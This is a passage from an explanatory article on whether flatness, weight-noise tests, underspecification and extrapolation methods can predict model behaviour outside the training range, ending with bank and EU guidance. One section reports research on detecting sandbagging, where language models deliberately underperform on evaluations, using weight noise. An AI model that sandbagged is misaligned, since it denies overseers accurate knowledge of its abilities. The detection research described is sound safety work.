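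The pattern does not hold on PACS. StyleAug did best there, although it makes no copies near the originals and gave the sharpest network on CIFAR-10. PixMix gave the flattest network on CIFAR-10 but did no better on PACS than training without augmentation. The PACS networks were separate, so their flatness may have differed. StyleAug varies the style of its images, and PACS tests networks on an unfamiliar style, so this similarity probably mattered more than flatness. On OfficeHome, only AugMix beat training without augmentation, and by just 0.3 points.

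### A flatness measure for convolutional networks

Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, avoid random noise altogether. For image networks with a common type of final layer, they derive the exact trace of the Hessian for that layer. For one image it is

Σ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) × ‖φ‖²

where ŷⱼ is the probability the network gives to class j, and φ is the averaged signal entering the layer. Their measure multiplies each class's term by the squared size of its weights, to deal with the scaling problem of absolute noise.

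Researchers trained 84 versions of the ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes. Flatter versions had a smaller gap between training and validation loss, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and only 0.12 for VGG-16.

The validation images came from the same source as the training images, so none of the experiments tests a shift in the inputs. The experiment that the paper describes as a distribution shift puts wrong labels into the training set instead.

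Another of their experiments shows that such a correlation can mislead. They trained 20 networks with each of four kinds of augmentation. Within each kind, flatter networks had smaller gaps. But the networks without augmentation were the flattest on average, at 2.51, and had the largest gap, 0.265. Those with Mixup were the sharpest, at 5.04, and had a gap of 0.194. A tester who chose the flatter of two typical networks, one from each of these two groups, would have chosen the one with the larger gap.

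The formula also doesn't use the correct label. With two classes, the sum of ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) is about 0.002 when a network assigns 99.9 per cent probability to one class, whether that class is right or wrong, and 0.5 when it assigns equal probability to both. Hein and colleagues showed that a ReLU network's confidence can approach certainty far from its training data. Flatness computed on such inputs would make the network look very flat, because the sum shrinks much faster than ‖φ‖² grows.

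### Comparing finished networks on shifted data

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the link directly by comparing large groups of trained networks. They measured each network's adaptive sharpness on its training data and its error on both ordinary and shifted test data. For every pair of networks in a group, they checked whether the sharper one had the larger error. They summarised the results with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper network has the larger error in every pair, 0 if it does in half of them, and −1 if it never does.

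The first group was 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different settings. Their errors on ordinary test images ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, which was wide enough to test whether a measure could predict error. The shifted sets contained sketches, other artistic renditions and photographs that networks often misclassify. Without the correction for the size of the classifier's scores, the flattest networks tended to have the largest errors on both ordinary and shifted images. With the correction, sharpness mainly reflected whether a network had been trained with dropout or a similar technique, which did not distinguish networks with low error from those with high error.

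They next compared CLIP, a network pretrained on a much larger dataset than ImageNet, and 71 versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. They could not use sharpness to pick out the best of these 72 networks on ordinary ImageNet images. On all three shifted sets, the flatter networks were consistently worse.

The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, probably explains this. Larger steps tend to lead to flatter minima, but they also move the network further from the features it learnt in pretraining, which work better on shifted images. Flatness here mostly reflected how the network was trained. In other settings large steps help, and flatness would then go with better accuracy.

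The BERT comparison is the cleanest because the networks differed only in their random seeds. All 50 had learnt to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they scored almost the same on ordinary test sentences. On one part of HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts such as counting shared words, their accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04. At 0.04, someone who chose the flatter of two networks would get the better one 52 per cent of the time, barely above chance.

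These comparisons used worst-case sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested the image networks with random changes, as in a weight-noise test, and reached similar conclusions, so switching to random changes doesn't make sharpness a reliable predictor of behaviour out of range.

To check whether large datasets or the transformer architecture had hidden a real effect, they trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on the much smaller CIFAR-10. They kept only networks with a training error of at most 1 per cent, so that each was close to a minimum. Among ResNets with the same augmentation settings, sharper networks had larger test errors. Across settings, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they corrected for the size of the scores. For transformers, it was −0.68 without that correction. The relationship was even less clear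 on corrupted images.

They also show why no single definition of sharpness can work for all data. In a simplified linear model, one suitably scaled average-case measure equals the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, and its worst-case counterpart equals the largest size. A model with coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) is flatter on average than one with (1, 1, 1, 1), because its sum is 2 rather than 4, but it is sharper in the worst case, because its largest coefficient is 2 rather than 1. Which model generalises better depends on whether the true relationship involves one variable or all four, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

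This is consistent with the gains from SWAD. A training method can improve accuracy on new sources and also produce flatter networks, while flatness remains a poor way to rank networks trained in other ways. A tester, however, is more concerned with ranking networks than with how to train them.

### Other findings since 2023

More recent work has not settled the dispute, and most of it concerns ordinary generalisation. On the favourable side, *Flatness After All?* (Shoham and Mor-Yosef, 2025) replaces the usual summaries of curvature with a "soft rank", which roughly counts the directions in which the loss curves appreciably. It shows that, under some further conditions, this measure captures the expected gap between training and test loss for calibrated models, those whose stated probabilities match how often they are right. It also reports good estimates for models that are not overly confident.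 Distribution shift often damages calibration, so these conditions are hard to rely on out of range. *Rényi Sharpness* claims that another measure correlates strongly with generalisation, but it also cites a 2023 result that some of the flattest models fail to generalise.

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, by contrast, argues that sharpness depends on the function a network has to learn. In its experiments with artificial classification tasks, tighter decision boundaries could make a network sharper even when it generalised perfectly. Suppose one classifier has to separate days at 29.9 °C from days at 30.1 °C, and another has to separate 25 °C from 35 °C. If noise moves each boundary from 30 to 31 °C, the first classifier starts making mistakes and the second doesn't. The first is more sensitive to noise because its task is harder, so this sensitivity doesn't show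 that it's a worse model.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) likewise cites theory and experiments in which sharp minima generalise well. It also gives one reason people find flatness attractive, which is that a flat network can store its weights less precisely without losing accuracy, suggesting that it has learnt something simpler. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) concludes that the relationship between flatness and generalisation "remains disputed". That seems fair for ordinary test data, but for shifted data, the direct comparisons of finished networks give little reason to trust flatness.

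### A robustness certificate that failed

A robustness certificate goes beyond correlation by guaranteeing that no change to an input below a stated size can raise the loss by more than a stated amount. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, refutes a published certificate that calculated this size from the flatness of a network's last layer.

The certificate wrongly set the slope of the loss to zero for every example, which left only curvature terms, and these are tiny for small changes. At a minimum of the loss, only the average slope over the training set has to be zero. The slopes of individual examples can be large and cancel out in the average.

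Opazo's counterexample has three training points, all with the input 1. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0, so the best possible model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. Raising that probability slightly would lower the loss on two points and raise it on the third by an equal total amount, so the three slopes cancel although none is zero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a class 1 point by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 allowed by the certificate's formula. For a permitted rise of 0.0001, the formula certifies every input change up to about 0.03, although a change of 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times the permitted amount.

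The repair puts the missing slope back:

rise in loss ≤ ‖g‖‖d‖ + (D²/8)‖d‖²

Here d is the change in the features (the signals entering the last layer), g is the slope of the loss for that example, and D is the largest distance between the weights of any two classes. In the counterexample, g has size 0.231 and D is 0.693, so the bound for a change of 0.01 is 0.002317, and the actual rise is 0.002316. The largest change that can be certified for a permitted rise of 0.0001 shrinks from 0.03 to about 0.0004.

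The problem also appears in real networks. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, Opazo changed the features of 2,048 test images in the direction that raised the loss fastest. For changes of up to 0.3 per cent of the features' size, the loss rose by more than the old curvature term in every case. The repaired bound held in all 71,680 measurements. It was typically within 4 per cent of the actual rise for the smallest changes but 38 times too high for changes of 1 per cent.

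Even a correct certificate of this kind covers only small changes, and only changes to the features. To cover changes to the input, the tester also needs a limit on how strongly the rest of the network can amplify them. For a move from 30 to 40 °C, the bound would probably be too loose to be useful.

### Weights that the data never use

The clearest case in which flatness says nothing about out-of-range behaviour involves a feature that is always zero in the data. Suppose the council opens cooling centres on days above 35 °C, and the town's model takes the number of open centres, z, as a second input. The model is

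f(t, z) = f(t) + wz

where f(t) is the network that joins points on the demand curve. On every recorded day z is 0, so wz is 0 whatever the value of w. The slope of the loss in w is also 0, so training leaves w at its random starting value. (Weight decay would pull it towards zero, but that is a habit of the training method and reflects nothing about cooling centres.)

Suppose five centres are open on a 40 °C day with a true demand of 162.5. Without the new term, the network predicts 147.5. The table shows the effect of three possible values of w.

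| w | Error from 0 to 30 °C, no noise | Error from 0 to 30 °C, σ = 0.1 | Prediction at 40 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 162.5 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 147.5 |
| −3 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 132.5 |

The errors are mean squared errors. No held-out score or in-range noise test can distinguish these models, yet the first is exactly right at 40 °C and the last is 30 units too low. Proportional noise doesn't help, because the noise on w is still multiplied by zero. A search for the most harmful change also fails, since no change to w affects the loss. The same happens in a classifier. In Opazo's formula for the last layer's curvature, every term for a weight contains the feature that the weight multiplies, so those terms are zero when the feature is zero.

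A weight can therefore have zero curvature either because it hardly matters for any input or because the model never used it on the data. Only the first reason is reassuring, and a test on in-range data can't distinguish the two. This is an extreme case of underspecification, where several models fit the data equally well.

The feature doesn't have to be zero every day. If one centre is open one day in a thousand, noise with σ = 0.1 on w raises the average squared error by 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001, which is too little for a tester to notice among the other effects of the noise. Categories that are rare or absent in the training data, such as an uncommon occupation, behave much the same way when a model gives each category its own weight.

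### What the spread of predictions measures

An obvious remedy is to run the noisy copies on out-of-range inputs and measure how widely their predictions vary. For the town's original network, with σ = 0.1 on its six weights, the predictions have a standard deviation of 4.8 at 30 °C and 7.1 at 40 °C. The larger spread at 40 °C is a warning that small differences in the weights change the predictions more there.

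The noisy copies all start from the same trained weights, so they share whatever mistake those weights make at 40 °C. Their scatter therefore doesn't measure the error, which grows from 0 to 15 units over the same ten degrees. Adding more copies only makes the estimate of the scatter more precise.

The tester also determines how widely the predictions scatter by choosing the noise level, σ. With σ = 0.1, about 95 per cent of the predictions fall between 134 and 161, just below the true value of 162.5. With σ = 0.01, the range is 146 to 149, and with σ = 1 it is about 9 to 286. The tester cannot tell from the readings up to 30 °C which noise level would give a range that contains the true value as often as it should.

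Ranking models by their scatter can put a worse model ahead of a better one. The network that correctly predicts 162.5 has one more noisy weight than the original network, so its predictions scatter slightly more. A one-weight model that always predicts the training mean of 107.5 scatters by only 0.1 but is wrong by 55 units.

The scatter measures disagreement among models whose weights are very close. Networks trained separately can disagree much more, as the 50 BERT networks did on HANS, and adding noise to any one of them may reveal little of that disagreement. Narrow scatter is therefore no reason to trust a prediction, although wide scatter is a reason to distrust one.

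### Sensitivity and later fine-tuning

Weight noise is better suited to predicting the effects of deliberate changes to the weights, such as when developers fine-tune a pretrained language model to follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied whether longer pretraining makes a model more fragile under such changes in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*.

In one study, researchers trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added Gaussian noise, scaled to the weights' initial spread, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The longer a model had trained, the more the same amount of noise raised its perplexity. The model without noise kept improving with training, so the noisy model also improved at first, but it got worse once the growing damage from noise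 outweighed those gains. With more noise, this decline began after less training.

Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. The researchers could show why in a simplified linear network, which learns the features of the data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s², but noise on the new weights raises it by about 2dγ²s, where d is the width of the network and γ is the noise level. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the increase is 0.5s. Learning a feature of strength 0.8 still reduces the noisy network's loss, because it lowers the loss by 0.64 while the noise adds 0.40. For a feature of strength 0.4, the reduction is 0.16 and the noise adds 0.20, so learning it increases the loss overall.

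A larger model, OLMo-1B, also shows signs of this effect. It has about a billion weights, and it improved on standard benchmarks throughout pretraining. But after instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2 per cent worse on several benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Both versions came from a single training run and had different learning rates when they were saved, which could have affected the comparison. The experiments with small models avoided that problem. The researchers did not see the effect in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, so its importance for larger models is uncertain.

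The models that had trained longer performed better with their weights unchanged but were more sensitive to noise, so testers also can't assume that a steadier model is a better one.

### When noise raises the score

Noise normally lowers a model's accuracy or leaves it about the same. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, treat a clear rise as a sign that the model had been scoring below its real ability. (Sandbagging means deliberate underperformance in a test.)

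Tice and colleagues raised the noise level σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeated the sweep with five sets of random draws. They then calculated

improvement ratio = best score with noise ÷ score without noise

The ratio is a model's best accuracy with weight noise divided by its accuracy without noise, so a model that improves from 40 to 60 per cent has a ratio of 1.5. Across several language models and benchmarks, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models working normally and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models known to be underperforming. A simple classifier using only this ratio distinguished the two kinds with 96.2 per cent accuracy.

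Choosing the best of about 500 noisy scores pushes the ratio above 1 by chance, which probably explains much of the rise in the normal models. A tester therefore needs a normal model's ratio on the same benchmark for comparison. A universal cut-off would be hard to set because the gap between 1.14 and 1.18 is so small.

A high ratio also doesn't always mean that the noise has uncovered real ability. If a model scores 5 per cent on questions with four options, noise that makes it guess at random will raise its score to about 25 per cent and give a ratio of 5. The original score is suspicious because it is far below chance, but the noisy score is not evidence that the model knows the subject. For that, the tester needs a noisy score well above 25 per cent.

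*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) found no strong evidence that weight noise would have changed the outcome of its detection exercise. Score gains from other methods were an unreliable sign that a model was hiding ability, and sometimes appeared in models that hid nothing.

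## What can be claimed where there are no observations

Withholding data, generating inputs and adding weight noise can all expose a bad model. None of them can bound a model's error at 40 °C unless the tester also assumes something about demand on such hot days.

### Why in-range data cannot limit the error

Suppose two towns have identical records from 0 to 30 °C. In the first, demand keeps following D(t) and reaches 162.5 at 40 °C. In the second, every air conditioner is already at full power at 30 °C, so demand stays at 122.5.

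Training on either town's records produces the same model, with the same held-out score, the same response to weight noise, and the same prediction for a 40 °C day. Because the true demands on such a day are 40 units apart, that prediction is wrong by at least 20 units in one of the towns, and a tester can't tell from the records which town that is.

The towns' demand at 40 °C can differ by any amount. Suppose a tester concludes from in-range data that a prediction p for a 40 °C day is wrong by at most E. A third town could have the same in-range records but a demand of p + E + 1 on that day, so the error would exceed E. The same argument works for any larger E, with a different third town. It applies to every error limit calculated from the in-range readings and the model, including limits based on the scatter of the model's noisy copies at 40 °C.

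Requiring a smooth curve doesn't limit how high demand can be at 40 °C. Adding 0.04(t − 30)³ to demand above 30 °C raises it by 40 units at 40 °C but leaves the value, slope and curvature at 30 °C unchanged. Replacing 0.04 with 40 raises demand at 40 °C by 40,000 units and still leaves all three unchanged.

People know roughly how much power air conditioners use, so nobody expects a town's demand to rise by 40,000 units in ten degrees. That knowledge comes from outside the readings. Tests that withhold some readings also depend on outside knowledge, because they are informative about 40 °C only if demand there behaves much as it does just below 30 °C.

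### Equal test scores and different behaviour

Ordinary training leaves the same kind of ambiguity in real models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar scores on held-out data from the same source as the training data. To detect this, they train a model several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, and compare the resulting models on stress tests.

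One experiment used 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds, and 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
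| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Two copies with nearly the same ImageNet score could easily get 17 and 22 per cent of the pixelated images right. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor guide to its score on the altered ones, since the correlations were weak and their 95 per cent confidence intervals all included zero.

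The ordinary scores were still useful for comparing two very different networks. BiT scored about 10 points higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet and also did better on every stress test. But the scores couldn't be used to distinguish between copies of a network that were within a fraction of a point of each other.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies and tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on these photographs than on the standard test set. Two copies had similar calibration (how well their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies) on every familiar camera but clearly different calibration on the new one.

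Underspecification also affects models with only a few adjustable numbers. A standard epidemic model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of about

β − 1/D

and the case counts reveal only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. The two versions fit the early cases equally well, but in the first about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, compared with about 4.5 per cent in the second. More early case counts can't settle the matter. D'Amour and colleagues explain that epidemiologists use other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

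Later and independent results are consistent with this. The 50 BERT networks that Andriushchenko and colleagues compared differed widely on HANS despite nearly equal ordinary scores. D'Amour and colleagues replicated earlier reports of such instability in language models and found that the seed used in pretraining matters too. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that ordinary training can't guarantee good performance on shifted data and that developers need additional information about the task. It proposes a method for training several different models that fit the data, and uses the number of such models to measure how far the solution is from unique.

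If the copies disagree, at least some of them are wrong, but they can also all agree and be wrong. For example, fifty ReLU networks for the town could all continue their 30 °C slope up to 40 °C, predict about 152.5 there and be wrong by 10 units.

### What an assumption about the slope buys

Suppose an engineer knows that each extra degree above 30 °C adds between 3 and 5 units of demand. Demand at 40 °C must then lie between

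122.5 + 10 × 3 = 152.5 and 122.5 + 10 × 5 = 172.5

The town's formula satisfies this condition, because its slope rises from 3 at 30 °C to 5 at 40 °C.

With these limits, the tester can bound a model's error without a reference answer. The tree's prediction of 122.5 is wrong by at least 30 units, and the Gaussian process's prediction of 107.5 by at least 45. The network that predicts 152.5 is wrong by at most 20. A prediction of 162.5, midway between the limits, can't be wrong by more than 10.

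The table shows how the possible range at 40 °C depends on the assumption.

| Assumption about demand above 30 °C | Possible demand at 40 °C | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anything | Unlimited |
| It never falls | 122.5 or more | Unlimited |
| It changes by at most 5 units per degree | 72.5 to 172.5 | 100 |
| It rises by 0 to 5 units per degree | 122.5 to 172.5 | 50 |
| It rises by 3 to 5 units per degree | 152.5 to 172.5 | 20 |
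| It follows the same quadratic formula | 162.5 | 0 |

*Engression* generalizes the last column. It defines extrapolation uncertainty as the most that two functions can differ within a distance δ of the training support, if both satisfy a given assumption and agree everywhere on the support. For linear functions, this is zero. For functions whose slope stays between −L and L, it is 2Lδ, which gives the 100 in the third row. For functions that are only required to always increase or always decrease, it is infinite.

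A narrow range is useful only if the assumption behind it is true. If every air conditioner reached full power at 33 °C, demand would stop rising at 132.4. The range of 152.5 to 172.5 would then be wrong, and we could not tell from the readings up to 30 °C.

### Taking the limits from the data

The engineer's limits of 3 and 5 came from outside the data. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) instead take the limits from the training data by assuming that the function is no more extreme outside the support than inside it. In the simplest version, its slope in any direction stays between the lowest and highest slopes on the support.

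For one variable, let m and M be the lowest and highest slopes on the support. For any x above the data and any point x₀ in the support,

f(x₀) + m(x − x₀) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + M(x − x₀)

The method computes both limits from every available x₀ and keeps the tightest. In the town, the slope runs from −3 at 0 °C to 3 at 30 °C, and the tightest limits come from x₀ = 30. They put demand at 40 °C between 92.5 and 152.5, but the true value is 162.5. The assumption fails because the slope keeps growing after 30 °C.

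The same method can limit the curvature instead of the slope. The town's curve has a curvature of 0.2 everywhere between 0 and 30 °C, so both limits equal

122.5 + 3 × 10 + ½ × 0.2 × 10² = 162.5

which is exactly right. But if demand stopped rising at 33 °C, the method would still return 162.5 with no margin at all, and the true value would be 132.4. The tester therefore has to decide which property of the curve will stay within its observed limits, and the choice matters more than the calculation.

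A withholding test can sometimes rule out an assumption. With training data only up to 25 °C, the highest slope is 2, so under the first version of the assumption, demand at 30 °C is at most 110 + 5 × 2 = 120. The recorded demand is 122.5, so the tester can reject that version. Passing such a test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because an assumption can hold up to 30 °C and fail at 33 °C.

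In practice the exact slopes are unknown. Pfister and Bühlmann estimate them from the predictions of any fitted model at the training points, so the method works with forests as well as networks. They also suggest an extrapolation score, the gap between the upper and lower limits divided by the typical noise in the readings. A score above 1 means the uncertainty from extrapolation may exceed the noise. With noise of 3 units, the town's first pair of limits gives a score of 60/3 = 20 at 40 °C, and the second pair gives 0.

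They compared this score with distance from the training data in simulations where half the test points were outside the support. When they accepted points in order of distance, the error rose sharply after about half of them. When they used the score, they could accept about three-quarters before the error rose sharply, because the score also identified points outside the support where the function was predictable. However, they built the simulated functions to satisfy the assumption about slopes, so this is the method's best case.

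### Noise that reveals the next few degrees

*Engression* extrapolates using information that most regression methods ignore, the way the readings scatter. An ordinary regression model assumes that noise affects the output:

Y = g(X) + η

*Engression* instead assumes that noise affects the input before the function acts on it:

Y = g(X + η)

Suppose the town's thermometer is at the airport, and the temperature around homes differs from its reading by up to 3 °C. On some days when the thermometer reads 30 °C, the homes are at 33 °C and demand is 132.4. The records therefore contain some information about demand at 33 °C, although no reading is above 30 °C.

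To use it, the method fits the whole distribution of outputs at each input instead of only the average. It trains a network that takes the input together with random numbers and returns a possible output. The training loss for each reading is

average |Y − Y₁| − ½ × average |Y₁ − Y₂|

where Y₁ and Y₂ are two independent outputs of the network for the same input. The first term rewards outputs close to the observed one. The second rewards variety, so the network can't simply return the same value every time.

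The main theorem concerns an unlimited amount of data. If the largest training input is x_max and the noise is never larger than η_max, the method recovers g for every input up to

x_max + η_max

For the town, this is 30 + 3 = 33 °C, and reaching 40 °C would require noise of up to 10 °C. More noise therefore extends the range, the reverse of its usual effect.

The theorem requires the noise to be symmetric and to actually act on the input. The function must be smooth, nonlinear, and consistently rising or falling, at least near the edge of the data. For simplicity, the theorem also assumes that the training inputs extend indefinitely in the other direction, so the proof has to cover only one edge.

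Beyond 33 °C, the method still needs a limit on the slope. If demand rises by at most 5 units per degree, the curves that fit the data can differ by up to 5 × (10 − 3) = 35 units at 40 °C, compared with 50 for a method that fits only the median.

The main question is whether the noise acts on the input or the output, and the data provide some evidence. Noise of 3 °C in the input barely changes demand near 15 °C, where the curve is flat, but moves it between 114.4 and 132.4 at 30 °C, where the curve is steep. Equal scatter in the readings at both temperatures would therefore count against the assumption that the noise acts on the input. Greater scatter on hot days would support that assumption but not prove it, since people's habits could also vary more on those days.

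*Engression* includes a small example in which the assumption is false. The true curve is quadratic, the noise affects only the output, and the training inputs take just two values. The method then fits nearly a straight line through the average outputs at those two inputs. For the town, a line through the readings at 20 and 30 °C gives 142.5 at 40 °C, which is closer than the tree's prediction but still 20 units too low.

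Shen and Meinshausen compared engression with ordinary regression on air-quality data, predicting one pollutant from another after training only on the lowest quarter of the input's values. They used networks with three to nine layers and trained each ten times. Ordinary regression's predictions varied widely beyond the training range, especially with more layers. Engression stayed accurate for some distance and then began to drift, as the theorem would suggest.

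### Why conformal intervals lose their guarantee

Conformal prediction is a popular way to put an interval around any model's predictions, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the model being good. The tester keeps back some readings from training, say 99, and measures the size of the model's error on each. For a 90 per cent interval, the tester takes the 90th smallest error, q, and reports

prediction ± q

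If the new day comes from the same source as the 99 readings, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest.

The network that joins points on the demand curve 5 degrees apart has errors of at most 0.625 between 0 and 30 °C, and q is about 0.62. At 40 °C the interval is 147.5 ± 0.62, but the true demand is 162.5. The guarantee doesn't apply because this day can't have come from a source that never produces 40 °C days.

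One version of the method handles distribution shift by reweighting the held-out readings to match the conditions in which the model is used. For a 40 °C day, every held-out reading gets a weight of zero, so the correct interval includes every possible demand.

The guarantee is also an average over all days. If 5 per cent of days reached 40 °C, both in the kept-back readings and in use, a 90 per cent interval could miss the true value on every one of those days and still contain it on 90 per cent of days overall.

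Pfister and Bühlmann checked 80 per cent intervals on two real datasets, one relating the dry weight of a tree's leaves to its crown area and the other relating the age of abalone, a shellfish, to their measurements. They divided each dataset into eight parts, first at random and then by crown area or shell length, and withheld each part in turn. The standard intervals, including conformal ones, contained about 80 per cent of outcomes on the random parts but too few on some of the sorted parts. Intervals widened using the slope limits did not fall short in this way, though they were sometimes wider than necessary. This suggests that the assumption about slopes suited both datasets, but Pfister and Bühlmann acknowledge that nobody can check it where there are no data.

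### What official guidance asks testers to do

From 2011, US bank supervisors' main guidance on models was a letter known as SR 11-7. It asked banks to check how small changes in a model's inputs and parameters affect its output. It also recommended trying a wide range of values, including extreme ones, to find where the model becomes unstable or inaccurate.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces the same joint guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies rescinded, including a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

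The new guidance's sections on testing and validation suggest testing on held-out data and on data from a different period, comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and examining outliers. They don't mention sensitivity analysis or extreme inputs. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and doesn't cover generative or agentic AI.

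Suppose a bank's model of loan defaults was trained on years with unemployment between 3 and 8 per cent. If it predicts defaults well in a later year with 6 per cent unemployment, the bank can claim that the model still works under familiar conditions. It can't claim that the model predicts well at 12 per cent unemployment without results from a year that bad. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank could also enter 12 per cent and check the output. A plausible, stable result would show that the model doesn't break down at 12 per cent, but not that its forecast is accurate.

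Engineers can instead turn to ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on neural-network robustness. ISO/IEC (2023) describe it as a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods, which prove that a network has a stated property. ModelStar's guarantees are one example. A proof can cover every input in a region, even one without data. For the town's network with 5-degree segments, a proof could show that the prediction never decreases as the temperature rises from 30 to 40 °C and stays between 122.5 and 147.5 over that range. Both statements are true, but the prediction at 40 °C is still 15 units too low. Because a proof covers only the network's output, claims about the town's actual demand need separate evidence.

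In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults inside the system or in its surroundings. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, after an amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

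Article 15 doesn't prescribe a test or pass mark, so the provider has to match each claim to its evidence. Held-out accuracy supports a claim about conditions like those in the test data. A weight-noise test supports a claim of resilience to small faults in the stored weights, and an input-noise test supports a claim of resilience to small measurement errors. To claim accuracy in a heatwave, the provider needs readings taken during one, or an assumption about hot days that it states and can defend.
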